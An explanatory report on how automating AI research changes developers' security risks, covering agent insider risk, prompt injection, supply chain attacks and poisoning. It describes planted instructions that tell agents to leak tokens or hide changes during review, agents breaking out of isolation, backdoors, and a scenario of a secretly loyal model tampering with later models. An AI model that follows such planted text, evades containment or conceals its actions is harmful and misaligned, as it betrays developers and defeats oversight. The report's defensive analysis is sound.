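# Security risks of automated AI development, and whether security spending should keep pace

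## How AI takes part in building AI, and what a developer has to protect

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI models. It ranges from partial help, such as a model that drafts code for an engineer, to a process that involves no people. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term similarly, counting any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation and calling research "fully automated" only when AI systems run all of it. No developer has fully automated its AI research, but companies such as OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, now give a large part of the work to research agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps to do development work inside the company.

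A research agent needs to read a developer's code and data and start jobs on its machines, and these are the things a thief or saboteur would most like to reach. Automation therefore changes the developer's security problem. Whether the developer should spend more on security as AI does more of the research depends on what AI systems do at each stage of building a model, and on what the developer could lose at that stage.

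### The steps of making a model

The first step is deciding what to try, and people still do most of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sorted the output of the company's research agents by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models. But some staff who work on pretraining, the first long stage of training, reported working out ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

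For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic tested its models' research judgment. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had gone off on a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The test tracks how the models improve, but it doesn't compare them fairly with people, because Anthropic chose moments where the human had gone wrong.

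AI also helps prepare training data. A language model learns first from a huge body of text and later from smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples. Developers use existing models to write some of those examples, filter out bad ones and grade answers, so part of what a new model learns comes from an older model. OpenAI staff cited by iXBT think people are still better than models at judging whether the data are good.

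Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring program rates the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A training environment consists of the task, the simulated computer in which the model works, and the scoring program. Agents also build environments, but not reliably. OpenAI put their success rate at 29% for building training and evaluation environments.

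Training code is the software that turns data and environments into a model, including the programs that spread the work over many thousands of chips. AI now writes most of this code at Anthropic, and an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can enter the codebase. Anthropic found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company also gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks for a faster version that passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. OpenAI's results on everyday work are more mixed. Its agents succeeded at 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according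 to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Once the code is in place, researchers launch a training run and monitor it for faults. OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, found that agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks but only 35% of launch tasks. Its subtitle, *The jagged frontier*, refers to this kind of unevenness. Agents have also taken over much of the troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them.

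Evaluation means testing a model's abilities and behavior during and after training. Agents succeed at 58% of analytical tasks at OpenAI. AI systems also do some of the judging, including judging each other. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often its research agents succeed, and Anthropic used a Claude model to decide whether a coding session with Claude had gone well. Many of the published figures on automation therefore depend partly on AI judgments.

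In one demonstration, agents carried a small project through nearly all these steps. Anthropic had them work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The demonstration is good evidence that agents can search hard for a high score once people have defined how the work is scored.

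The last step is release, which people decide on. Agents write some of the software for it, but they are still weak at this work, with a 25% success rate on code for the systems that serve a model to its users. A developer's own staff and agents use a new model well before the public does. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic this autumn and found that unreleased internal models were behind the company's faster progress. Because a model can help build its successor before any outsider has tried it, a developer has to protect the model before release.

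### Four ways to measure automation

People who say AI does "most" of the research may mean any of several quantities. The simplest is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). The share was above 80% in May, and in the low single digits before February 2025. It measures only who wrote the code, and an engineer may have specified every line in advance or barely glanced at it.

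The share of research tasks that agents finish unaided is a closer measure of their independence. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The company acknowledges that some of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. When tasks completed with help are also counted, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before OpenAI's September report needed a person to step in at least once.

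Developers can also measure inputs, in money or computing time. OpenAI's median researcher had agent usage worth $2,400 a day in October at the prices outside customers pay, up from $1,500 in September. For the heaviest tenth of users, it was about $23,000 or more. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Such spending is easy to record, but it rises whether or not the agents produce anything of value.

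Most people want to know how much faster AI itself is improving, which is the hardest thing to measure. The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into one index of capability, and since October 2025 this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty.

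I would treat these numbers with caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much on trust. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Other trend lines also look flatter. Fist and colleagues noted in August that independent benchmarking by Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent speedup, and OpenAI's progress on its own version of Epoch's index has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against the 14 that Epoch estimates from late 2024 onward. METR did have data on unreleased models, which public benchmarks miss. I expect this explains some of the difference, but nobody outside can check how much.

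Anthropic's own figures show how widely the measures can differ. In the three months to the end of September, its engineers each added more than 45 times as much code a day as they had on average in 2024. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The capability index rose 1.9 times as fast.

A simple calculation explains part of the gap. METR (2026) did it in July, when the increase in code was eightfold. Suppose researchers spent a share β of their time coding before AI arrived, and their code output then rises by a factor of M while the rest of their work goes no faster. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula for combining inputs, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of M^β. If β is one half and M is 8, that factor is about 2.8. If M is 45, it is about 6.7, still far above 1.9.

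The remainder has several likely causes. The formula counts a new line of code as worth as much as an old one, which is doubtful, and Anthropic itself said the earlier eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. Progress also depends on more than researchers' output, because experiments have to wait for chips, and as agents speed up the easy steps, the slow ones take up more of the total time. The twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

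Each measure tracks a different security exposure. The share of code shows how much of the company's software is written by AI. Unaided tasks show how much work AI does without human involvement, and agent use shows how much activity inside the company comes from software with access to its systems. Acceleration shortens how long a defense stays adequate. A company that tied its security budget to code per engineer would have multiplied that budget by 45, while one that tied it to the pace of progress would have almost doubled it.

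### What a developer has to protect

The best-known asset is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are at least a definite set of files, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers.

Algorithmic insights, the know-how for training better models, are much harder to protect than model weights. They are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. Many involve no hacking, and a remark over dinner can be enough. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a few stolen ideas could save a rival a great deal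 of time and hardware. Someone who has the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them.

Data and training environments are valuable to a thief, and a saboteur can alter a model by tampering with them. Computing power also needs protection, because anyone who gains control of a developer's chips can run a model on them or stop the developer from using them. Chips are also easy to switch from one use to another. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power allotted to experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

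A developer also has to protect its evaluation results from tampering, because it relies largely on them to decide whether to continue a training run, release a model or give an agent wider access. If someone alters the tests, the scores or the AI system that does the grading, the developer will make those decisions on false information and may not find out for a long time.

Security specialists group harms to such assets under three properties. Confidentiality means that only people and systems with permission can see something. A researcher who describes an unpublished training method in a conference talk breaches it. Integrity means that nobody has changed data, code or models without permission. An intruder who edits a scoring program so that a dangerous model passes its safety test damages integrity, even if they steal nothing. Availability means that systems work when their users need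 them. Anthropic lost some availability when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, with no attacker involved. Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours.

These properties can conflict. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs the isolated workspaces used in training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It gave up availability to protect the other two. The amount of reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Any estimate of what security costs should include such delays, along with salaries and software.

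### RAND's five security levels

Calling a company "secure" means little without naming the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, therefore introduced a scale in which each level describes a system that can probably stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
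| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists who try the same trick on everyone | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies and their equals, in a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
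| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies, in a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to algorithmic insights. Their first two levels amount to good industry practice. The third adds formal classification of data, programs against insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers. The fourth and fifth would change working life at the company, with sealed facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without government help, and it might take years to put in place.

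The scale describes what a developer would need to keep a given asset from a given attacker, but not whether the protection is worth the price. A company might sensibly aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Both reports are mainly about theft, so a high level mostly describes how well a developer keeps its assets confidential. This limit matters more once agents do the research, because an agent with valid credentials could delete a company's data or corrupt its test results even if the weights were well guarded.

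### Where security meets alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to have the aims and behavior its developers intend. It is distinct from security, because a thief can still steal a perfectly aligned model, and keeping outsiders off the servers does not fix a badly aligned one.

The two problems come together in insider risk, which is the risk of harm from a person or AI system that already has authorized access. Companies have long worried about employees who sell secrets, and about well-meaning ones who click on a malicious link. A research agent is also an insider, because it works inside the company's systems with permissions the company gave it. At OpenAI, agents now work several hours for every hour a human researcher works, so they already account for most of the working time inside its research systems.

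An agent with access could do damage because an outsider tricked it with a planted instruction, because it bypassed a restriction to finish its task, or because training gave it aims that nobody wanted. Most people would call the first a security problem and the last an alignment problem, but they may look the same in the logs, which would show an authorized account doing something it should not have done. Narrow permissions, complete records and a second approval for dangerous actions help in all three cases, even when nobody knows why the agent acted. Security measures limit the harm each such action can do, and better alignment makes these actions rarer.

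Alignment and security also depend on each other. Developers use evaluations to learn whether a model is aligned, and these are of little use if the model, or anyone else, could have tampered with them. Security increasingly relies on AI systems, such as the Claude reviewer that checks code Claude wrote. If author and reviewer share a flaw, the reviewer could miss the problems that flaw causes in the code.

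An AI agent differs from a human insider in ways that can help or hurt the developer. A company can record everything an agent does and shut it off in seconds, which it cannot do to an employee. But unlike employees, a thousand agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so an attacker who finds an instruction that fools one of them can expect it to work on many of the others.

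## What an attacker can reach when AI agents do the research

A research agent needs much of the access that a human researcher has, but it logs in differently. A researcher usually has a personal account and logs in with a password and a second check, such as a code on a phone. An agent has to log in with nobody present, so it uses a token, a string of characters that gives any program that has it access to an account. Many agents may share one token, or an agent may use the token of the person who started it. The company then can't tell from its records which agent took an action, or whether the person did.

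AI companies have published little about how many accounts their research agents hold, but evidence from elsewhere suggests that agents often have more access than they need. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports that agents on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, often hold a token that can change a project's code, a command line on the machine that tests it, or access to its stored secrets. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes a system for running coding agents at LiteLLM, a company whose software connects programs to many AI models. The agents only had to propose code changes, but the system held the organization owner's GitHub token, which gave full control of every repository. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company also saw cases in which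 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, included a user's GitHub token in its output, from which it could pass into a log.

Agents also work faster than people and at all hours. An agent can run hundreds of commands before anyone looks at what it is doing, so an attacker who controls one has time to do damage. An agent may open dozens of manuals, forum posts and bug reports to fix a single error, and it often receives parts of a page that a browser never displays. It may also set up a new workspace for each task and install the same package from the public internet many times a day.

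*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) reviews 128 papers and concludes that there is a trade-off between flexibility and security. It rates agents on seven dimensions, including how far the agent can trust what it reads, how sensitive its data are, who decides its sequence of steps and which tools it can use. A research agent that browses the web, sees unpublished methods, plans its own work and runs commands is near the risky end of most of these dimensions. An outsider can attack such an agent without an account at the company by controlling something the agent will read or install.

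### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent carries them out as if they came from its user. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

Nakibly and Babo found an example in the GitHub project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In July 2026 someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report, but its raw text included a comment that GitHub doesn't display to people. The comment was addressed to the project's agent for spotting duplicate reports. It described a made-up "maintenance verification mode" and instructed the agent to copy the project's access token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might print it.

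The same kind of attack could reach a training job. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a training run is slow. The agent searches for the error message and opens a forum post that an attacker planted. The post contains hidden text, disguised as the official fix, with instructions to change a setting and load a file. The agent edits the job's configuration, describes the edit as a performance fix and submits the job under its own valid account. The change is small and plausible, so a busy reviewer approves it. The run now uses the attacker's file, which might contain poisoned training data or a program that steals passwords.

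This attack works only if the agent opens the page, the model follows the hidden text, the agent's account has permission to change the job, and the reviewer misses the change. A developer can try to stop it at any of these steps. Most published measurements cover only whether the model follows the text.

### How often models follow planted instructions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported attack success rates near 100% across models and scenarios in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower rates from a later competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, and in most scenarios an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed this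 in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for coding agents was 2.51%. Some of the coding scenarios used copies of TRL and veRL, open-source libraries that researchers use to train language models.

The drop from near 100% is smaller than it looks, because the rate depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 8.5% of attempts, but at least once in every scenario. They beat even Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios. However, the attackers could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

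Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model tested, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against every other model. Attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A developer therefore gains little protection by mixing several companies' models against an attacker who can beat the most robust one.

Anthropic's tests of later models show how much the setting matters. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reported those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the 2026 competition, made the general test in the last rows.

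| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

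Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Models have clearly improved, and a coding agent in a closed environment is now hard to fool. But a research agent rarely works in such a closed environment, and an attacker who can try 200 times is far more likely to succeed than one who can try once.

### One document in a million

A low attack success rate may still be too high if agents read enough documents. Suppose one outside document in a million contains an attack that succeeds. A hundred people who each read 20 outside documents a day read 2,000 in total, so on average they encounter a successful attack once every 500 days. A thousand agents that each read 200 a day read 200,000 in total, so they encounter one every five days.

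If N readers each read r documents a day and a fraction p of documents succeed as attacks, the expected number of successes per day is Nrp. If the documents are independent, the chance of at least one success within d days is about 1 − e^(−Nrpd). For the thousand agents, this chance is 63% after five days and about 95% after fifteen.

The value of p is the most doubtful part. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, code proposals and comments for hidden attacks on other people's agents and confirmed 43, or one in 3.3 million. At that rate, the thousand agents would meet an attempted attack about every 17 days. Most attempts would fail. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, four never complied, and the other, a small, fast model, complied in 19% of cases. At that 19% rate, an attack would succeed about every 87 days. One in a million therefore looks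 too high for ordinary GitHub text and a strong model. But the search covered only text that people can't see, so it missed any attack written in plain view.

Attackers also choose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran. Nine used the real names of that agent's tools or output fields, so their writers had studied how the project worked. A leading AI developer should therefore expect many more attacks than the average project. The average rate across GitHub is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who plants text in the manual of a library that the developer's agents use every day.

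The documents aren't independent either, because agents on similar tasks open the same pages, and agents that run on the same model tend to react alike. Successful attacks therefore tend to come in clusters, though the expected number stays the same. The developer might see nothing for months and then have forty agents follow the same planted instruction in an afternoon. Such a burst would be easier to notice than forty separate attacks, but it would leave less time to respond.

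The comparison with people is even weaker. It uses the same probability of obeying a given document for a person as for an agent, but people can't be fooled by text they can't see, and they fall for other things, such as fake login pages. The example is more useful for comparing small and large amounts of reading by agents. If agents read a hundred times as much outside text, p must fall by a factor of a hundred to keep the number of successful attacks from rising. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate on Gray Swan's test fell by a factor of less than three.

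### Software from strangers

An attacker can also get in without fooling any model. Nearly all software depends on packages that other people wrote, which depend on further packages, and together these form the software supply chain. Someone who alters one popular package can run code on the machine of everyone who installs the new version, with the same permissions as the person or agent who installed it.

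LiteLLM suffered such an attack in October 2026. Help Net Security cited one security company's estimate that its package had about 23 million downloads a week. Wang traces the attack to May, when someone at the company published a configuration file containing the master key to its agent platform. Staff noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the owner's GitHub token, then used that token to extract more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.

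On October 21 the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections on the release system and point it at a malicious copy of the code. The attacker then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally required a device locked in the company's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes more often. The attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

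The malicious version of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, for under two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. The malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, and it searched for cloud passwords and the login files of coding agents, including Codex and Claude. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could access. No affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote.

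The release appeared at about 4:40 a.m. in California. Few researchers there install software at that hour, but agents may be working all night. A developer could make its agents wait a few days before installing any new version. This would have avoided the attack, but it would also delay security fixes unless someone approves them manually.

LiteLLM had already suffered a similar attack in March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) linked it to Trivy, a security scanner that the company used to check its own code. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for only about 40 minutes, but some users received them without asking for LiteLLM, because another package installed the latest version automatically. Attackers prefer developer and security tools because these often run with high privileges and can reach passwords, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain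 Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). Other AI packages have also been compromised. In May, attackers compromised one from the French developer Mistral AI, according to LiteLLM's later *Security Update* on that attack. In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's package for building agents and published two malicious versions in roughly half an hour, according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

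### Flaws in the code that agents write

Agents also add to the software an attacker can exploit. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) tested GitHub's Copilot on 89 programming tasks in which security mistakes are common, and found that about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2022) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Both studies used models now years out of date, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model makes such mistakes.

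Daily code per engineer at Anthropic has grown more than 45-fold since 2024, so the number of flaws per line would have to fall by the same factor to keep the number of new flaws per engineer constant. Better models and automated review may achieve some of that reduction. But a model that makes a mistake once is likely to make it in many places, so an attacker who finds one such flaw knows what to look for elsewhere.

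Some flaws are deliberate. Nakibly and Babo describe a small game bot whose owner has a coding agent build features that users request. One request contained hidden instructions for the agent to award the requester a million points whenever someone used a new command, and to keep this secret during review. Such a request doesn't look like hacking, and it works if the agent treats whatever a user asks for as part of the specification.

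The programs that run agents also have flaws. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can install skills written by strangers. Within months of its release in November 2025, researchers had recorded over 100 vulnerabilities in it, five of them critical.

### Using the infrastructure or rewriting it

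How much damage a hijacked agent can do depends on which parts of the company's systems it works on. In Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes between agents that use the company's computing cluster and agents that develop it. Agents that use the cluster work much as the company's researchers do. They submit jobs to a scheduler, which decides when and where each job runs, and the cluster stops each job from touching anything outside its permissions. Agents that develop the cluster rewrite the scheduler, the core of the operating system and the drivers that connect the chips. Flaws in this code, whether accidental or planted, could remove the barriers that contain every other agent.

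Shlegeris is mainly worried about AI systems that plot against the company, but the difference between using the cluster and rewriting its software matters just as much when an outsider controls the agent. An agent that only uses the cluster could still corrupt training data or start an unauthorized copy of a model. An agent that rewrites the software could also disable permission checks and the logs that would reveal what it had done.

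A company might let agents do this work for several reasons. New chips and network equipment need new low-level code, and some recent routers let customers program them. Agents might also make existing code much faster, though Shlegeris guesses that most gains in training efficiency will come from parts that don't affect security. Security can also be a reason, since a company that fears hidden flaws in other people's software may have its agents replace that software quickly. This would swap old, well-tested code for new code that few people have read.

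A company may also give up isolation without rewriting anything. Today researchers accept some waste to save their own time, such as rebuilding a complete software environment for each job so that one person's work can't break another's. This also keeps them out of each other's files. If labor becomes abundant and chips stay scarce, the company has less reason to accept the waste. Shlegeris describes a scenario in which AI labor grows about ten thousandfold while computing power grows sevenfold, so each worker has roughly a thousandth as much. Agents might then share a server, or even an account, and coordinate among themselves. Any shared hardware can also leak information, because one program can infer what another is doing from how busy the chip is. Preventing such leaks usually means leaving some hardware idle.

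Shlegeris is quite unsure how far any of this will go. Cheap AI labor could also improve isolation, because agents can work under fine-grained permission rules that would take human researchers too much time. But companies do give up protection for speed, as LiteLLM did when it relaxed its release approvals. OpenAI's agents already do some infrastructure work, but the company's published success rates don't show how much of it involves security-critical code.

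### Treating the model as an untrusted component

Better training alone can't guarantee that a model will resist every planted instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, starts from this premise. It proposes that developers treat the model as an operating system treats an unknown program. They should assume that it may attempt anything, and have separate software check every action against fixed rules before it takes effect.

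An agent should have only the permissions its task needs, and every request should pass through a check that can't be bypassed. The agent must not be able to alter the rules or the software that enforces them, and secret information must go only to places permitted to receive it. One attack on Claude Code exploited a gap in these protections. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable. Hidden instructions caused the agent to read secret keys and ping an address that contained them, and the address lookup sent the keys to the attacker.

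In the slow training run example, the developer could give web access to an agent that can't submit jobs, and let the scheduler accept files only from an approved list. The planted forum post might still fool the model, but the job would never load the attacker's file. Narrower permissions would also have limited the LiteLLM attack, because a token that could only propose changes wouldn't have let anyone take over the release system.

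Such limits can't stop an agent from doing its permitted work badly. If the agent's job is to choose settings, and the forum post recommends one that makes the model slightly worse, no permission rule forbids the change. Much of research consists of choices like this, so the developer needs other safeguards, such as repeating important experiments or comparing results with those of an agent that hasn't read the same pages.

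The rules are also hard to write. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its maker can list the permissions it needs. A research agent's needs change with each request and often during the task, and someone has to translate a request like "find out why this run is slow" into exact permissions. Another language model could do the translation, but attackers could fool that model too. Tracking secrets is just as hard. Security software can label each piece of data by its source and follow the labels, but a language model mixes everything it reads. Its output then has to carry the labels of all its inputs, and soon nearly everything counts as both secret and untrusted.

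In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, agents got around their isolation through a shared service for software packages. This seems to support the common objection that a capable enough model will break out of any container. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the container was badly built, because the service could make internet requests that the agents could not. That is a fair description of the failure, but large companies have many such services, and each could contain a similar gap.

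The approach also depends on the software that enforces the limits being sound. At an AI developer, this includes the scheduler, the operating system and the tools that isolate jobs. If agents rewrite that software, untrusted agents are writing the limits meant to restrain them. A developer that relies on system limits therefore has to keep agents out of this code, or check their changes to it far more strictly than their other work.

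## Tampering that passes from one model to the next

A prompt injection usually affects an agent only while the planted text is in its context. If an attacker tampers with what a developer uses to build a model, the effect can last as long as the model is in use and may pass to later models it helps build. An integrity failure in model development is an unauthorized change to data, code, rewards, tests or weights that gives the developer a model it didn't mean to build, or a false picture of what its model does. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on models into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests tend to expose sabotage, but subversion can stay hidden for a long time.

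An attacker poisons data by adding or altering training examples, often to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write flawed code only for users whose files contain a certain company's name. Poisoned data can also give a model a constant bias that needs no trigger. Backdoors can also arise without an attacker, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how models can accidentally learn trigger-dependent bad behavior from their training data.

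An attacker who alters the rewards in reinforcement learning changes which behaviors the model learns. For example, an intruder could edit a scoring program so that code passes even if it skips a permission check. The model would then learn to skip the check, although no document in its training data recommends this. If the scores come from another model, the attacker can poison the data used to train that model, as Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr did in a 2023 experiment. Falsified evaluation results don't change the model, but they could let a backdoored model pass its safety tests and help build the next one.

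### Thompson's compiler

Programmers have known since at least 1984 that flaws can reproduce themselves, when Ken Thompson published his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). The lecture is about compilers, which turn human-readable source code into binaries that machines run. The C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers built each new version with the old one.

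Thompson showed that a compiler can contain something its source code does not. Suppose programmers want a compiler to understand a new symbol for a vertical tab. They first write the tab's numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source and build a new binary. That binary translates the symbol correctly, so they can then replace the number in the source with the symbol. Every later version gets the number from the binary that compiled it, though the number no longer appears in the source.

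Thompson used the same trick for an attack. He made the compiler check whether it was compiling the Unix login program and, if so, add a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second check that made the compiler insert both pieces of code whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then restore the clean source, and every compiler built from it would still contain the attack. According to online notes titled *Trusting Trust*, he carried this out inside his organization. Someone there noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself and rebuilt it from assembly code, which happened to stop the hidden code from being passed on.

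Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to test whether a suspect compiler's binary matches its source. The tester compiles that source with a second, trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final binary matches the suspect compiler's binary bit for bit, the source accurately describes that binary.

Tampering can pass from one model to the next because developers use existing models to help make new ones. A developer can inspect everything readable that goes into a new model and still miss a flaw, because data from an older model can carry the flaw and look harmless.

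The analogy is imperfect because Thompson's compiler reinserted its hidden code exactly every time. A new model learns from many sources besides an older model's output, so a flaw may weaken or disappear. This helps the developer, but the same inexactness rules out Wheeler's test. Two training runs on the same data don't normally produce identical weights, so a bit-for-bit mismatch wouldn't be evidence of tampering.

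A model might also have more ways than a compiler to pass on a flaw. Thompson's code looked for a fixed pattern, and a thorough enough rewrite of the compiler would have defeated it. A research agent with a hidden aim could change its method whenever the developer changed procedures. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses the term "secret loyalty" for cases where a model advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, describes a scenario in which such a model does most of a company's AI research and tampers with development so that later models share its loyalty.

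No published experiment has shown this whole sequence. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that researchers have shown some of its parts separately, including hidden behavior that survives safety training and traits that pass through filtered data.

### How few documents can install a backdoor

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models fairly safe because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote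 normally without the trigger phrase but produced gibberish after it.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% would have needed 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many. In later training, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. When Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate.

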